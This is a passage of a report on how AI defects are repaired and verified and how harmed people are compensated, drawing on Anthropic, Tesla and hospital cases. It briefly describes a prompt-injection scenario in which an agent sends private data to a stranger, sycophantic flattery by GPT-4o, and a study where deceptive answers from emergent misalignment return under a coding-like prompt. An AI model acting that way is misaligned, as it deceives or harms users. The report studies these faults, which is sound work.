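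Checking these repairs was hard because Anthropic's evaluations had missed the faults. *Anthropic*, a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Those controls protect users, but they would also make it harder to find out who had been hurt by a corrupted answer. Anthropic promised to run more evaluations and make them more sensitive. How much testing is enough to show that an intermittent fault is gone is a statistical question. Anthropic's head of reliability, Todd Underwood, apologised on LinkedIn. Neither the status log nor InfoQ's account mentions a refund or credit.

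The company did more in April 2026, after a month of complaints about Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

- On 4 March staff lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. They reversed this on 7 April, after users objected.
- On 26 March they released a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. They fixed the bug on 10 April.
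- On 16 April they added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. They removed it on 20 April.

Here the company gave more evidence about causes. For the third change, staff removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. They also ran their automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the forgetting bug. A newer model, Opus 4.7, found the bug when given enough surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is useful evidence about prevention, but it doesn't show that users' sessions had returned to normal.

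Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic executives first attributed the performance issues to changes made for speed and in response to feedback about usage, and pointed out that the public changelog had listed those changes. Anthropic did not publish the full explanation until 23 April, when it also reset usage limits for all subscribers. These limits cap how much a customer can use the service in a given period. The Decoder described the reset as compensation.

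The reset was at least fitting compensation. Anthropic believed the forgetting bug had also made people use up their allowance faster than expected, and the reset restored some of it. But every subscriber got the same thing, whether they had lost weeks of work or noticed nothing. Anyone who had cancelled in frustration got nothing, and a fresh allowance doesn't repair bad code a customer has already deployed.

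### Customers' losses and other people's

Software operations teams can restore some losses very well, especially lost data. In 2015 lightning struck the power grid near a Google data centre in Belgium four times in two minutes, and many disks lost power. Google declared an incident early, told customers and moved unaffected machines out of the way before restarting the others. It lost only 0.000001% of the data on running machines. Customers' snapshots, which are copies of a disk saved at an earlier moment, were safe because Google stored them in several data centres. But the loss was permanent for the few customers whose latest changes had not reached the disk. Google still presents the incident as a success, probably rightly.

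Teams can sometimes correct wrong outputs by reprocessing the data. If a company has kept the inputs to a faulty billing job, it can fix the job, run it again and replace the invoices. Mistakes are harder to put right once people have acted on the results. For example, correcting an applicant's credit score doesn't get them a flat that the landlord has already let to someone else.

Cloud contracts also commonly promise service credits, which reduce a later bill when the service falls below an agreed standard. The standard is usually availability, so a model that gives bad answers all day still meets it if it responds promptly. The credit's size normally depends on what the customer pays for the service, which may be far less than what the failure cost.

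All these remedies go to customers. For many AI systems, the customer is an organisation and the person harmed is someone else. In the Australian case, where an AI scribe added a mention of psychedelic mushrooms to a patient's record, the software's likely customer was the medical practice. The supplier could correct the software, write an excellent post-mortem and credit the practice's account while the patient's record stayed wrong. The supplier may not know who the patient is, and only the practice can easily find and correct the entry. The supplier would therefore have to tell the practice what to look for, and the practice would have to treat the correction as part of the same incident.

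NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, lists updating the guidance by Nelson and colleagues as future work, along with clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. (SI stands for "super intelligence", but the bulletin covers harm from misuse and malfunction generally.) NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, set out one workstream on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction. The second would focus on harm, "particularly to national security and public safety", which is harm on a much larger scale than an error in one patient's file.

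## How can anyone tell that an AI defect has been fixed?

Engineers who fix ordinary software can usually point to the faulty line and to a test that failed before the change and passes after it. An AI model often has no such line, so whoever declares it fixed relies on a sample of its behaviour. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, several repairs passed the obvious test but failed a slightly different one.

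### Removing a cause or blocking a symptom

Companies can fix an AI system in at least seven ways. Some remove the cause of the fault, and others leave the fault in place but keep it from reaching people.

| Fix | What changes | Does it remove the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | An earlier version replaces the current one | Yes, if the newer version introduced the fault |
| Output filter | A separate check blocks bad answers | No |
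| Changed instructions | Staff rewrite the system prompt | Only if the old instructions caused the fault |
| Retraining | Further training alters the model itself | Sometimes, but it can also hide the fault |
| Data correction | Staff correct the records or documents behind the answers | Yes, if the system looks them up; if it learned from them, only after retraining |
| Restricted use | The company limits who may use the system, or for what | No, but fewer people meet the fault |
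| Withdrawal | The company ends the service | The cause goes with the system |

Editing a system prompt can remove the cause of a fault or only hide the fault, depending on where it came from. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts that the company blamed a change to the system prompt that directed Grok's response on a political topic. Deleting that change removes the cause. If Grok had learned the behavior in training, an instruction to avoid the subject would only have hidden it.

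An incident can also have several causes. Suppose an AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf, reads a web page with hidden instructions and obeys them by sending private data to a stranger. The developer could screen what the agent reads, or the deployer could block the site. Either step would stop a repeat of that attack, so passing a retest wouldn't show which weakness remained.

Blocking a symptom is sometimes at least as good as removing its cause. *GlitchPatch* (2026) deals with glitch tokens, fragments of text that language models handle erratically. The patch splits them into other fragments before they reach the model, without changing the model itself. Across ten models, it repaired about 85% of cases on average. Inputs that don't trigger the patch pass through unchanged, so it can't worsen the model's responses to them, a guarantee that retraining doesn't offer. But the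 fault returns when someone runs the model without the patch.

### Why one good answer proves little

A language model usually generates its words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer now and a wrong one an hour later. If a fault appears in one answer out of 50, there is about an 82% chance that ten retries won't show it.

The cause may also be spread across a vast amount of training data. Ezell and colleagues point out that when GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial. Undoing one of them might have stopped the flattery, reduced it or had no effect.

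A fix should also work when the harmful request is reworded. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given practical help with a harmful request. For each case, they used another model to write 29 related prompts. Nineteen were paraphrases, translations or misspelt versions of the same request, which a repaired model should refuse. The other ten were harmless prompts with a similar structure or vocabulary, which it should answer.

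They tried four repair methods on four of the models. Each method adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs. Some repairs that blocked the harmful variants well also made the model refuse harmless questions. It could refuse many of them even when its score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, hardly changed, so a company that checked only that score would have seen almost no damage.

Other repairs have held up better when the wording changed. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes Astra, a method for repairing models that write code. When the researchers tested it with a new phrasing, Astra still beat three rival methods and the unrepaired model in all six settings. Its average lead over the best rival was 22.0 points, compared with 17.4 under the original phrasing. However, a lead over rivals doesn't show how many faults were left. Code may also be a favourable case, because a program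 either passes its tests or doesn't.

### Repairs that hide the fault or wear off

Developers often respond to bad behaviour by training the model on examples of good behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tests this approach on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers trained GPT-4o first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The bad answers almost disappeared on the standard test, but they came back in substantial numbers on two of the eight test questions when the system prompt resembled the original coding data. The researchers found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1.

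This fault may be less common than it first seemed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, though these were among the largest. The misalignment appeared late in training, and stopping training earlier avoided it. But the paper warns that organisations routinely adapt models to their own purposes without realising that this can completely reverse earlier safety training. A hospital or a ministry could therefore accidentally undo its supplier's repair.

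A repair can stop working within a single conversation. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested whether a very small model could keep track of a fact that changed partway through a dialogue. Researchers tried to correct its errors by copying in an internal signal from a similar dialogue that the model had got right. This fixed 93% of failures when the question came right after the change, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation came first, including a later mention of the old fact. The percentages may not carry over to large commercial models, but a test that always puts the question right after the change would miss this kind of failure in a model of any size.

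### Repairs that break something else

*Trace2Skill* (2026) follows an AI agent that works on spreadsheets using written instructions, which the researchers patched repeatedly. At one step, 57 tasks went from failing to passing and 21 went from passing to failing. At another, 26 tasks improved and 46 got worse. The tasks that broke were mostly unrelated to the failure the patch was meant to correct, so retesting that failure alone would not have found them.

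How much a patch harms a model's general performance varies between models. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a patch that adds a learned prefix to a model to make it less toxic. On a deliberately difficult set of prompts, the patch cut Llama-2-7B's toxic rate from 92.5% to 18.3%, while the model's general test score fell only slightly, from 45.7% to 45.1%. Aya-23's toxic rate fell from 88.3% to 1.7%, but its general score dropped from 49.4% to 44.0%. Llama-2-7B improved greatly, though few people would call it fixed with a toxic rate of 18.3%.

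Ordinary updates carry the same risk. *Beyond Learning* (2026) notes that a new version can fail at tasks the old one handled reliably, even as its overall scores rise. A repair therefore needs checking again whenever the model changes.

These are laboratory repairs, mostly on open models, and they don't reveal how often companies' own fixes fail.

### The rule of three

Suppose a team runs *n* tests on a repaired system and sees no failures. Let *p* be the true chance that any one use fails. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so if the tests are independent, all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, the team can rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value it can't rule out satisfies

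(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, and it is a good approximation once *n* is above about 30. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%. If people use the system 10 million times a day, that result is compatible with up to 10,000 failures a day. The real number may be much lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million clean tests.

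Tests can easily miss rare faults. A fault that affects one use in 10,000 would cause 1,000 failures a day in a system used 10 million times a day, yet 3,000 tests would miss it about 74% of the time. If exactly one of the 3,000 tests fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate rises from about 0.1% to about 0.16%.

All of this assumes, above all, that the tests resemble real use, because the bound applies only to the kind of input that the team sampled. In the GPT-4o experiment, no number of ordinary questions would have exposed a fault that appeared only with a coding prompt. If 1% of those 10 million daily uses involved such prompts and the tests included none, the bound would not cover 100,000 uses a day. A random sample of real conversations is the best protection, although privacy controls like Anthropic's can make such a sample hard to get.

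Other assumptions can fail too:

- The tests must be independent. A team that asks 100 questions 30 times each has run 3,000 tests, but for predicting how the system handles a new question it has something closer to 100, and a bound of 3%.
- Someone or something must recognise each failure. If an automated checker misses half of them, the true bound doubles to 0.2%.
- The team can't keep trying until it passes. Imagine 20 useless patches that each leave the failure rate at 0.1%. Each has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests cleanly, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%.
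- The system must stay as it was during the tests, including its instructions and the documents it consults.

### Did Tesla's Autopilot recall work?

A car maker can't run 30 million crash tests, so a regulator must judge the repair mainly by what happens on the road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has tried to do this for Autopilot, Tesla's combination of automatic steering and traffic-aware cruise control, which drivers must supervise constantly. NHTSA began investigating in 2021, after 11 reports of Teslas on Autopilot hitting parked emergency vehicles. It eventually found 467 crashes involving Autopilot, with 54 injuries and 14 deaths, according to Fortune (2024).

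On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall, conceding that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse by drivers. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to the company, lists the five parts of the remedy:

- an optional way to switch Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk, meant to reduce confusion about which functions are active
- stricter attention checks when a car approaches traffic controls off the highway
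- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot comes on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger and higher alerts on the screen of the Model 3 and Model Y

NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* records that the agency closed its investigation because of the recall and at the same time opened a second inquiry into whether the remedy worked. The document opening that inquiry, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), is dated 25 April 2024 and covers an estimated 2,031,220 vehicles. By then the agency knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. In nine, the car struck something in its path; in six, it lost control on a slippery surface; and in five, the driver had accidentally overridden the steering, which cancels automatic steering while the cruise control stays on.

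NHTSA had other reasons to doubt the remedy. When its testers obscured the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began between cars with the remedy and cars without it. In cars already on the road, the one-pull option was off by default, and testers could change the setting while driving. Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and collisions in turn lanes, and the agency wanted to know why the recall did not include them.

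Twenty crashes show that the remedy didn't end the problem, but it could still have made crashes rarer. Finding out would require comparing crashes per mile with and without the remedy. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly distance cars had driven on Autopilot in each condition. But software updates reach most cars quickly, leaving few unrepaired ones for comparison. By the end of 2025, Tesla had installed the remedy in 2,007,492 vehicles, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That installation rate doesn't show whether the remedy reduced crashes.

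Crash counts after a fix don't by themselves show whether it worked. Tesla reported 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, a monthly record and up from 135 in March (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). The total combines crashes involving Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious system. In a letter to NHTSA, two senators complained that the agency doesn't require companies to report miles driven and lets Tesla redact details of its crashes (Senator Markey's office, 2026). If Tesla's customers had driven 75% more miles with these systems on in July than in March, crashes would have risen by about that much with no change in safety.

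By early December 2026, NHTSA did not appear to have published any document closing or upgrading the inquiry, though no public source explicitly says the inquiry is still open. Safety experts cited by Fortune thought NHTSA could seek further remedies, make Tesla limit where Autopilot works, or have Autopilot disabled until Tesla fixes it.

Some faults are easier to judge. On 2 July 2026 NHTSA closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing the low hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla had released a software update in early 2022. Reports fell from 300 when the inquiry opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before it closed, according to a Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026). These are raw counts too, and some drivers may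 have stopped reporting the problem. But drivers notice when a car brakes for no reason, so such a steep fall over several years is fairly persuasive evidence of a fix.

### What a company should have to show

A defensible claim that a defect is fixed needs a stated cause, a test that reproduces the fault, an upper limit on how often the fault is likely to recur, a monitoring period and a rule for when to reopen the case. Air Canada's chatbot, which misled Jake Moffatt about bereavement fares, is simple enough to show how these requirements might work.

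The stated cause might be that nothing compared the chatbot's answers with the airline's policy pages. That claim would need evidence, which is why Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep activity logs and system documentation for investigators. If the cause is unknown, the company can record that it has contained the fault, but it shouldn't record a mechanism fix.

The test would ask the chatbot the bereavement question in a few hundred wordings, some of them late in a long conversation. The old version has to fail the test, because otherwise a pass by the new version wouldn't show that the defect was fixed. The test should also include related questions that the old chatbot answered correctly, to catch any new faults the fix introduced.

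To bound the failure rate, the airline could check the answers to 3,000 randomly chosen customer questions about refunds. If it found no wrong answers, it could claim a failure rate below about 0.1% for such questions. That may be good enough when an error costs a customer a few hundred dollars in air fare, which the airline can pay back, but it is hardly good enough for a system that steers cars.

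The same mathematics can set the length of the monitoring period. If a fault used to come to light λ times a month and nothing has changed, the chance of *T* quiet months is e^(−λ*T*), which falls to 5% when λ*T* is about 3. A fault that surfaced twice a month needs about six quiet weeks, and one that surfaced once a year needs three years. This assumes that people use the system and report its faults as much as before. Six quiet weeks would also be too short if people took longer than that to discover the fault. The chatbot had told Moffatt that customers had 90 days to apply for the lower fare, so some of those it misled might not discover the error for three months.

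NHTSA's handling of another Tesla feature, Smart Summon, offers a model for reopening cases. The feature lets an owner move a parked car by phone. Tesla issued six software updates while NHTSA was investigating crashes. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the agency closed the case in April 2026 because incidents were infrequent and minor. NHTSA wrote in its closing notice that closure "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist" (quoted in *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA*, 2026). It reserved the right to act again if circumstances warranted it.

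A company can be more specific about what would reopen a case. For the chatbot, one confirmed wrong answer about bereavement refunds could be enough, or a failed test after any update to the model, its instructions or the policy pages. The case should reopen when the symptom returns, because finding out whether the cause is the same may take weeks. If staff had to confirm the cause first, they could log each recurrence as a new incident and leave the old one marked as fixed.

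## What does medicine do for a patient harmed by an error?

Hospitals tend to respond to a serious error with two separate processes. In one, a team works out why the error happened and how to prevent another. In the other, the hospital tells the patient what happened, apologises and sometimes pays compensation. Either process can finish without the other, so a hospital may close its investigation while the patient is still waiting for an explanation.

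The separation is partly deliberate. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), an influential US guide to investigating errors, calls the investigation and disclosure to the patient "independent activities". The Foundation wanted to keep disclosure from interfering with the investigation, and it left the subject out of the guide.

### Learning from the error

A root cause analysis is a structured inquiry into the underlying causes of an incident. If a nurse sets a drug pump to ten times the right dose, investigators ask why the pump accepted the dose, whether someone interrupted the nurse and whether the ward was understaffed. The Foundation doesn't accept the nurse's mistake as a root cause, because another nurse in the same conditions could make it. The hospital must not use the findings to punish staff, as with blameless post-mortems in software. It handles crimes, patient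 abuse and deliberately unsafe acts separately.

RCA2, read as "RCA squared", stands for "root cause analysis and action". The Foundation added "action" because too many analyses had changed nothing. Within 72 hours of an event, someone scores it by how bad the harm was or could have been, and by how likely it is to happen again. A near miss can therefore get a full investigation when a minor injury does not. A team of four to six people who weren't involved in the event then has 30 to 45 days to find the causes and propose actions. The team grades the actions mainly by how little they rely on people remembering to do the right thing.

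| Strength | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubing that fits only the correct connector; removing unnecessary steps; one model of drug pump throughout the hospital |
| Intermediate | Checklists; software alerts about drug interactions; extra staff at busy times; two nurses who each calculate a dose independently |
| Weaker | Training; new policies; warning labels; a second person who checks the first person's calculation |

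By this ranking, asking a doctor to check an AI scribe's notes before signing them is a weak action.

Every review should produce at least one stronger or intermediate action, and each action needs a deadline, a measure of success and one named person responsible for it. If a hospital tries a new way to get staff to use hand gel, it might first check whether they use it in 95 of 100 observed encounters, and later whether infections have fallen by 20%. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from the American hospital risk managers' association, recommends a "loop closure" meeting within 60 days of the team's last one, where staff review the results, add actions if necessary and close out the plan. ASHRM also recommends audits to confirm that staff have kept to the changes for 12 to 18 months. This is a more demanding test than most software teams apply, but it covers only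 the hospital's procedures.

In practice, hospitals often choose weak actions. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 investigations of the most serious incidents in three Australian states. Using a version of the same hierarchy, it rated 6% of the recommendations strong, 51% medium and 43% weak. Only a fifth of the investigations had at least one strong recommendation, and 14% had no recommendations at all. The grading was arguably generous, because it counted reviewing or improving a policy as medium, whereas the Foundation lists new policies among the weaker actions. Rating those 250 recommendations weak would raise the weak share to about 62%.

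An earlier review by Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care Incident*, had similar findings. It covered 11 studies from several countries, 10 of which gave enough detail for grading. Of the 4,579 recommendations in those 10 studies, 223 (about 5%) were strong. The review also found little evidence that investigations had made care safer. The hierarchy ranks recommendations by type of action, so these percentages measure how ambitious hospitals' plans were, not how many patients they protected.

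Bowditch and colleagues suggest this happens partly because the clinicians who dominate investigation teams often lack training in how people interact with equipment and organisations, and partly because investigators may doubt that managers will pay for anything larger. A deadline probably makes this worse by making quick fixes more attractive, such as a training session that a hospital can complete in an afternoon.

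Harmed patients take part in the investigation mostly as witnesses. The Foundation wants teams to interview them and their families, hear their views on the proposed actions and tell them the findings. It keeps them off the team, partly because their presence could make frank discussion harder, and suggests including a patient representative unconnected to the event. Practice may fall well short of this. Only one of the 11 studies that Lea and colleagues reviewed mentioned interviews with parents of the children involved, and investigators had interviewed parents in two of 17 incidents.

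### Answering to the patient

A communication-and-resolution programme is a hospital's standing procedure for dealing with the person it has harmed. The University of Michigan and a veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, pioneered the idea, and by 2020 more than 200 US hospitals had begun to adopt it. Mello, Roche and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring successful implementation of communication-and-resolution programmes*, describe how it works in two Massachusetts hospital systems:

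1. **Disclosure.** A clinician, patient or lawyer alerts the hospital's risk managers. Staff talk to the patient about the event and note the conversation in the medical record.
2. **Investigation.** The hospital decides whether the event meets three conditions: the harm was severe, even if temporary; medical care caused it; and the care fell below the accepted standard. If so, the hospital's insurer reviews the case as well.
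3. **Explanation.** The hospital and the insurer meet the patient, who may bring a lawyer, and go through the findings.
4. **Apology.** They offer an apology suited to the circumstances and ask what the patient needs.
5. **Compensation.** If the event met the three conditions, they offer money without waiting for a claim. If it didn't, they may still waive a bill or hand out meal vouchers as a gesture of goodwill.

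The hospital also passes what it has learned to its safety staff, which is the main link between the two processes.

Every patient in the programme is owed an explanation, but compensation is only for those harmed by care that fell below the accepted standard. A patient badly hurt by care that met the standard gets an explanation and may have their bill waived.

### What happened in Michigan

The best-known evidence comes from *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010). In July 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began admitting fault and offering compensation whenever its own investigation found an error. If it found none, it explained why and defended the claim vigorously. The study compared 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007, before and after the change.

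| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time from claim to resolution | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Closed claims that ended in payment | 50.5% | 42.8% |
| Paid claims per year | 53.2 | 31.7 |

Claims ended about five months sooner, and lawsuits fell by almost two-thirds. This was important because many hospitals had feared that honesty would invite lawsuits. But the study had no comparison group. Michigan had capped some malpractice damages in 1994, and claims were falling across the state in the later years of the study.

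It is less clear how patients fared. A "resolved" claim could be one that the hospital had rejected, so faster resolution didn't always mean faster payment. The hospital paid fewer claims a year even though reports of incidents and concerns to its risk managers rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008. Kachalia and colleagues suggest that care may have become safer, that an honest answer may have satisfied some patients, or that the hospital may have resisted weak claims more firmly. They acknowledge that the fall in paid claims might also raise concern that staff weren't disclosing every error. The data aren't enough to settle this, because the hospital didn't record whether it or the patient had started each claim. The data also cover only people for whom someone opened a claim, so they don't show what share of all injured patients received anything.

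### Programmes that disclose but don't pay

Other hospitals have been more willing to talk to patients about errors than to offer them compensation. Five hospitals in New York City tried a programme that covered 125 cases, according to AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare research. All five reported better communication with patients, but none consistently offered compensation without being asked. Mello and colleagues (2020) report that the hospitals offered compensation in only one in six of the cases in which substandard care had caused harm. The hospitals mostly kept their earlier practice of settling when the error was obvious, the harm was serious and the family complained. In Washington State, six facilities put just 30 events through a similar programme in 20 months, and only one changed how it paid compensation.

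A patient in such a programme might be worse off if an apology and a sympathetic meeting persuaded them not to pursue a good claim. The hospital would then record fewer lawsuits and lower costs.

Supporters reply that this is a failure to run the programme properly, and they point to Massachusetts. *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism About Communication-And-Resolution Programs* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) followed events there from 2013 to 2015 and found that staff generally kept to the procedure. In 91% of events, the patient didn't qualify for compensation. The median payment was $75,000, and only 5% of events led to a claim or lawsuit.

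The Hospitalist, a US medical trade publication, gives more of the study's numbers. The programme handled 989 events. Reviewers found substandard care in 241, and 55% of those, or about 133, also involved significant harm and so were potentially eligible. After further review, the hospitals and insurers offered money in 43 cases and had paid in 40 by August 2016.

That is about a third of the potentially eligible cases and 18% of the 241 cases with substandard care. The 18% is hardly more than New York's one in six, although the 241 include cases with little or no harm and the New York figure doesn't. Further review may have correctly found that many patients didn't qualify, but the insurer, which would have to pay, took part in that review. The case for Massachusetts is stronger where patients took legal action. Insurers judged that 22 of those 47 events deserved compensation, offered it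 in all 22 and had settled 20.

Mello and colleagues (2020) credit the better results partly to written criteria, full-time project managers and good relations between the hospitals and insurers. One staff member said that paying a lot of money without a letter from a lawyer was a big cultural change. The interviewees ran the programme, so they may have described it too favourably, but written criteria seem clearly useful when staff have to justify a payment nobody requested.

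A later study did have a comparison group. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had a programme with similar hospitals that did not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four. The programme did not significantly change the other outcomes, including time to resolution, so Michigan's faster resolutions may have had other causes or may depend on how Michigan ran its programme. None of the four hospitals did worse, so there is fairly good evidence that honesty needn't raise a hospital's costs. There is much less evidence about how patients fare. According to a keynote talk published by the Betsy Lehman Center (2025), the patient safety agency in Massachusetts, strong evidence of benefits for patients and families "has been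 lacking".

The US government now asks hospitals about both processes separately. Medicare's Patient Safety Structural Measure awards up to five points, one for each area of safety. Having a dedicated team that analyses serious events, using a method such as RCA2, counts towards the point for learning. According to the Betsy Lehman Center, having a communication-and-resolution programme that includes "financial and non-financial reconciliation" counts towards the point for accountability. A hospital could earn the learning point without ever offering a patient compensation.

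Hospitals first reported on the measure between April and May 2026. Under CDC's *Patient Safety Structural Measure Protocol* (2026), they can claim any practice they carried out at any time in the previous year. They also meet the reporting requirement even if every answer is "No". Thomas Gallagher, a physician who studies these programmes, told UW Medicine that some organisations might be content to "just check the box".

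### England's duty of candour

England's statutory duty of candour has required National Health Service (NHS) trusts to disclose harmful incidents to patients since November 2014, and other care providers since April 2015. For NHS trusts, it covers unintended or unexpected incidents that cause death, severe or moderate harm, or prolonged psychological harm. The trust must tell the patient, or someone acting for them, as soon as reasonably practicable. It must give a truthful account of what it knows so far, say what further enquiries it will make, apologise and offer reasonable support. It must then put this in writing and report the results of the enquiries.

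Harm triggers the duty whether or not anyone was at fault, so a patient doesn't have to show negligence to get an explanation. But the apology need only express sorrow or regret, and a trust can meet the whole duty without paying the patient anything. Compensation claims go through a separate legal process.

Most countries have avoided legal mandates of this kind. *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* (Benjamin and Gallagher, 2026) names the UK and Australia as the exceptions. It describes research in the Australian state of Victoria, which found that a similar law had made hospitals' responses more reliable but that staff struggled to apply rigid requirements to very different cases.

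### When an NHS investigation can close

The NHS in England has rules for safety investigations that are separate from the duty of candour, and it has replaced them since the duty began. Under the Serious Incident Framework, revised in 2015, a trust had to investigate any incident that met a definition of "serious". Its replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, came out in August 2022, and trusts had about a year to switch.

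| | Serious Incident Framework | Patient Safety Incident Response Framework |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a full investigation | Incidents that meet the definition of "serious" | Incidents chosen under the trust's own plan for what it can learn, plus some that national rules require |
| Deadline | 60 working days for most investigations | Usually one to three months, at most six, with timing discussed with those affected |
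| Who closes it | The local body that paid for the care, once satisfied with the report and action plan | The trust's own leaders, while local NHS bodies oversee the system as a whole |
| Patients and families | Trusts should involve them and share the findings | Compassionate engagement is one of four main aims; families can raise questions for the investigation and comment on its findings |
| Remedy needed before closing | No | No |

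The older framework allowed a case to close before the trust had completed its preventive actions, as long as someone kept track of them. A serious incident could therefore be closed with neither the repair nor any compensation in place. The newer framework moves away from root cause analysis and towards studying how whole systems of care work. It also gives families more say in which questions the investigation should answer.

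The change disadvantages some families. A trust that already understands why patients fall on its wards may reasonably put its effort into preventing falls instead of investigating another one. The family of the patient who fell might learn a great deal from an investigation, even if the trust would learn little. The duty of candour still applies, so the family should get an account of what happened, though perhaps a less thorough one than under the old rules.

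### Compounded harm

Patient safety researchers use the term "compounded harm" for the further harm that a poor response to an error causes. A surgeon's mistake may leave a patient in pain, and months of silence, a defensive letter or an investigation that ignores the patient's account may then leave them distrustful and distressed. *Benefits and challenges of implementing statutory duty of candour in Victoria, Australia* (2025) links poor communication and a lack of openness to some of the most complex distress that harmed patients experience.

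An investigation can itself cause harm. Patient Safety Learning, a UK organisation, summarises research on past NHS investigations. The research found that families began with cautious hope but later realised they lacked the power, knowledge and support to take part properly. Organisations' fear of litigation led some families to sue. Staff also felt shut out, and often never got a full account of what had happened.

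If an organisation's response to an error can injure people, closing a case quickly and coldly may leave them worse off than when the case opened. The organisation would then have to put right the harm from its response as well as the original error.

New Zealand tried to address this kind of harm on a national scale. Surgeons had used surgical mesh, a synthetic netting, to treat incontinence, prolapse and hernias. Some patients developed chronic pain and other lasting injuries, and many felt that doctors had dismissed their complaints. In 2019 the Ministry of Health worked with restorative justice specialists from Victoria University of Wellington to hear from these patients. A restorative process starts by asking who suffered harm, what they need and who is responsible for meeting those needs. More than 600 people told their stories, some in group meetings called listening circles and others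 privately or online. Health agencies then agreed on actions and published them that December.

The university's evaluation, published in 2020, was broadly favourable. Most participants who gave feedback felt the process had met their needs, but restoring trust also depended on whether the agencies kept their promises. Participants had chosen to take part, and there was no comparison group, so the evaluation can't show how much of any improvement came from the process. Surgical practice was slow to change even after the participants had been heard. Health officials did not support a pause in the use of mesh for stress urinary incontinence until August 2023, more than three years after the actions were published.

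Unlike most countries, New Zealand has a public accident scheme that covers injuries caused by treatment without requiring proof of negligence, and patients generally can't sue for compensation. Officials could therefore listen with less fear that an admission would lead to a lawsuit. However, the scheme had turned down some mesh patients' claims, so being heard did not guarantee compensation.

### What would work for AI

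An AI company could copy several of these practices almost unchanged. It could tell people what it knows before it has found the cause, as English trusts must, and follow up when it learns more. It could write down in advance what kinds of harm it will pay for, as the Massachusetts hospitals did, although it would be better for someone other than the payer to apply the criteria. It could also ask people what they need. Air Canada offered Jake Moffatt, a passenger misled by its chatbot, a coupon when he wanted a partial refund.

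A test based on fault would be harder to apply to AI than the English trigger, which is a certain level of harm. Reviewers can judge a doctor's decision against an accepted standard of care, but there is no equally settled standard for how often a chatbot may give wrong advice.

Other practices depend on knowing the patient. A hospital has the person's name, address and medical history, so it can call them, arrange a meeting and estimate how much worse off they are. It often continues to treat them, which gives it a reason to regain their trust and lets it repair some of the damage. The developer of an AI model may have neither this information nor a continuing relationship with the person harmed.

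Errors by AI scribes are well suited to a communication-and-resolution programme, because the medical practice knows which patient's record is wrong. Once it learned of the fault, the practice could follow the programme almost step by step and check whether the false entry had affected any treatment.

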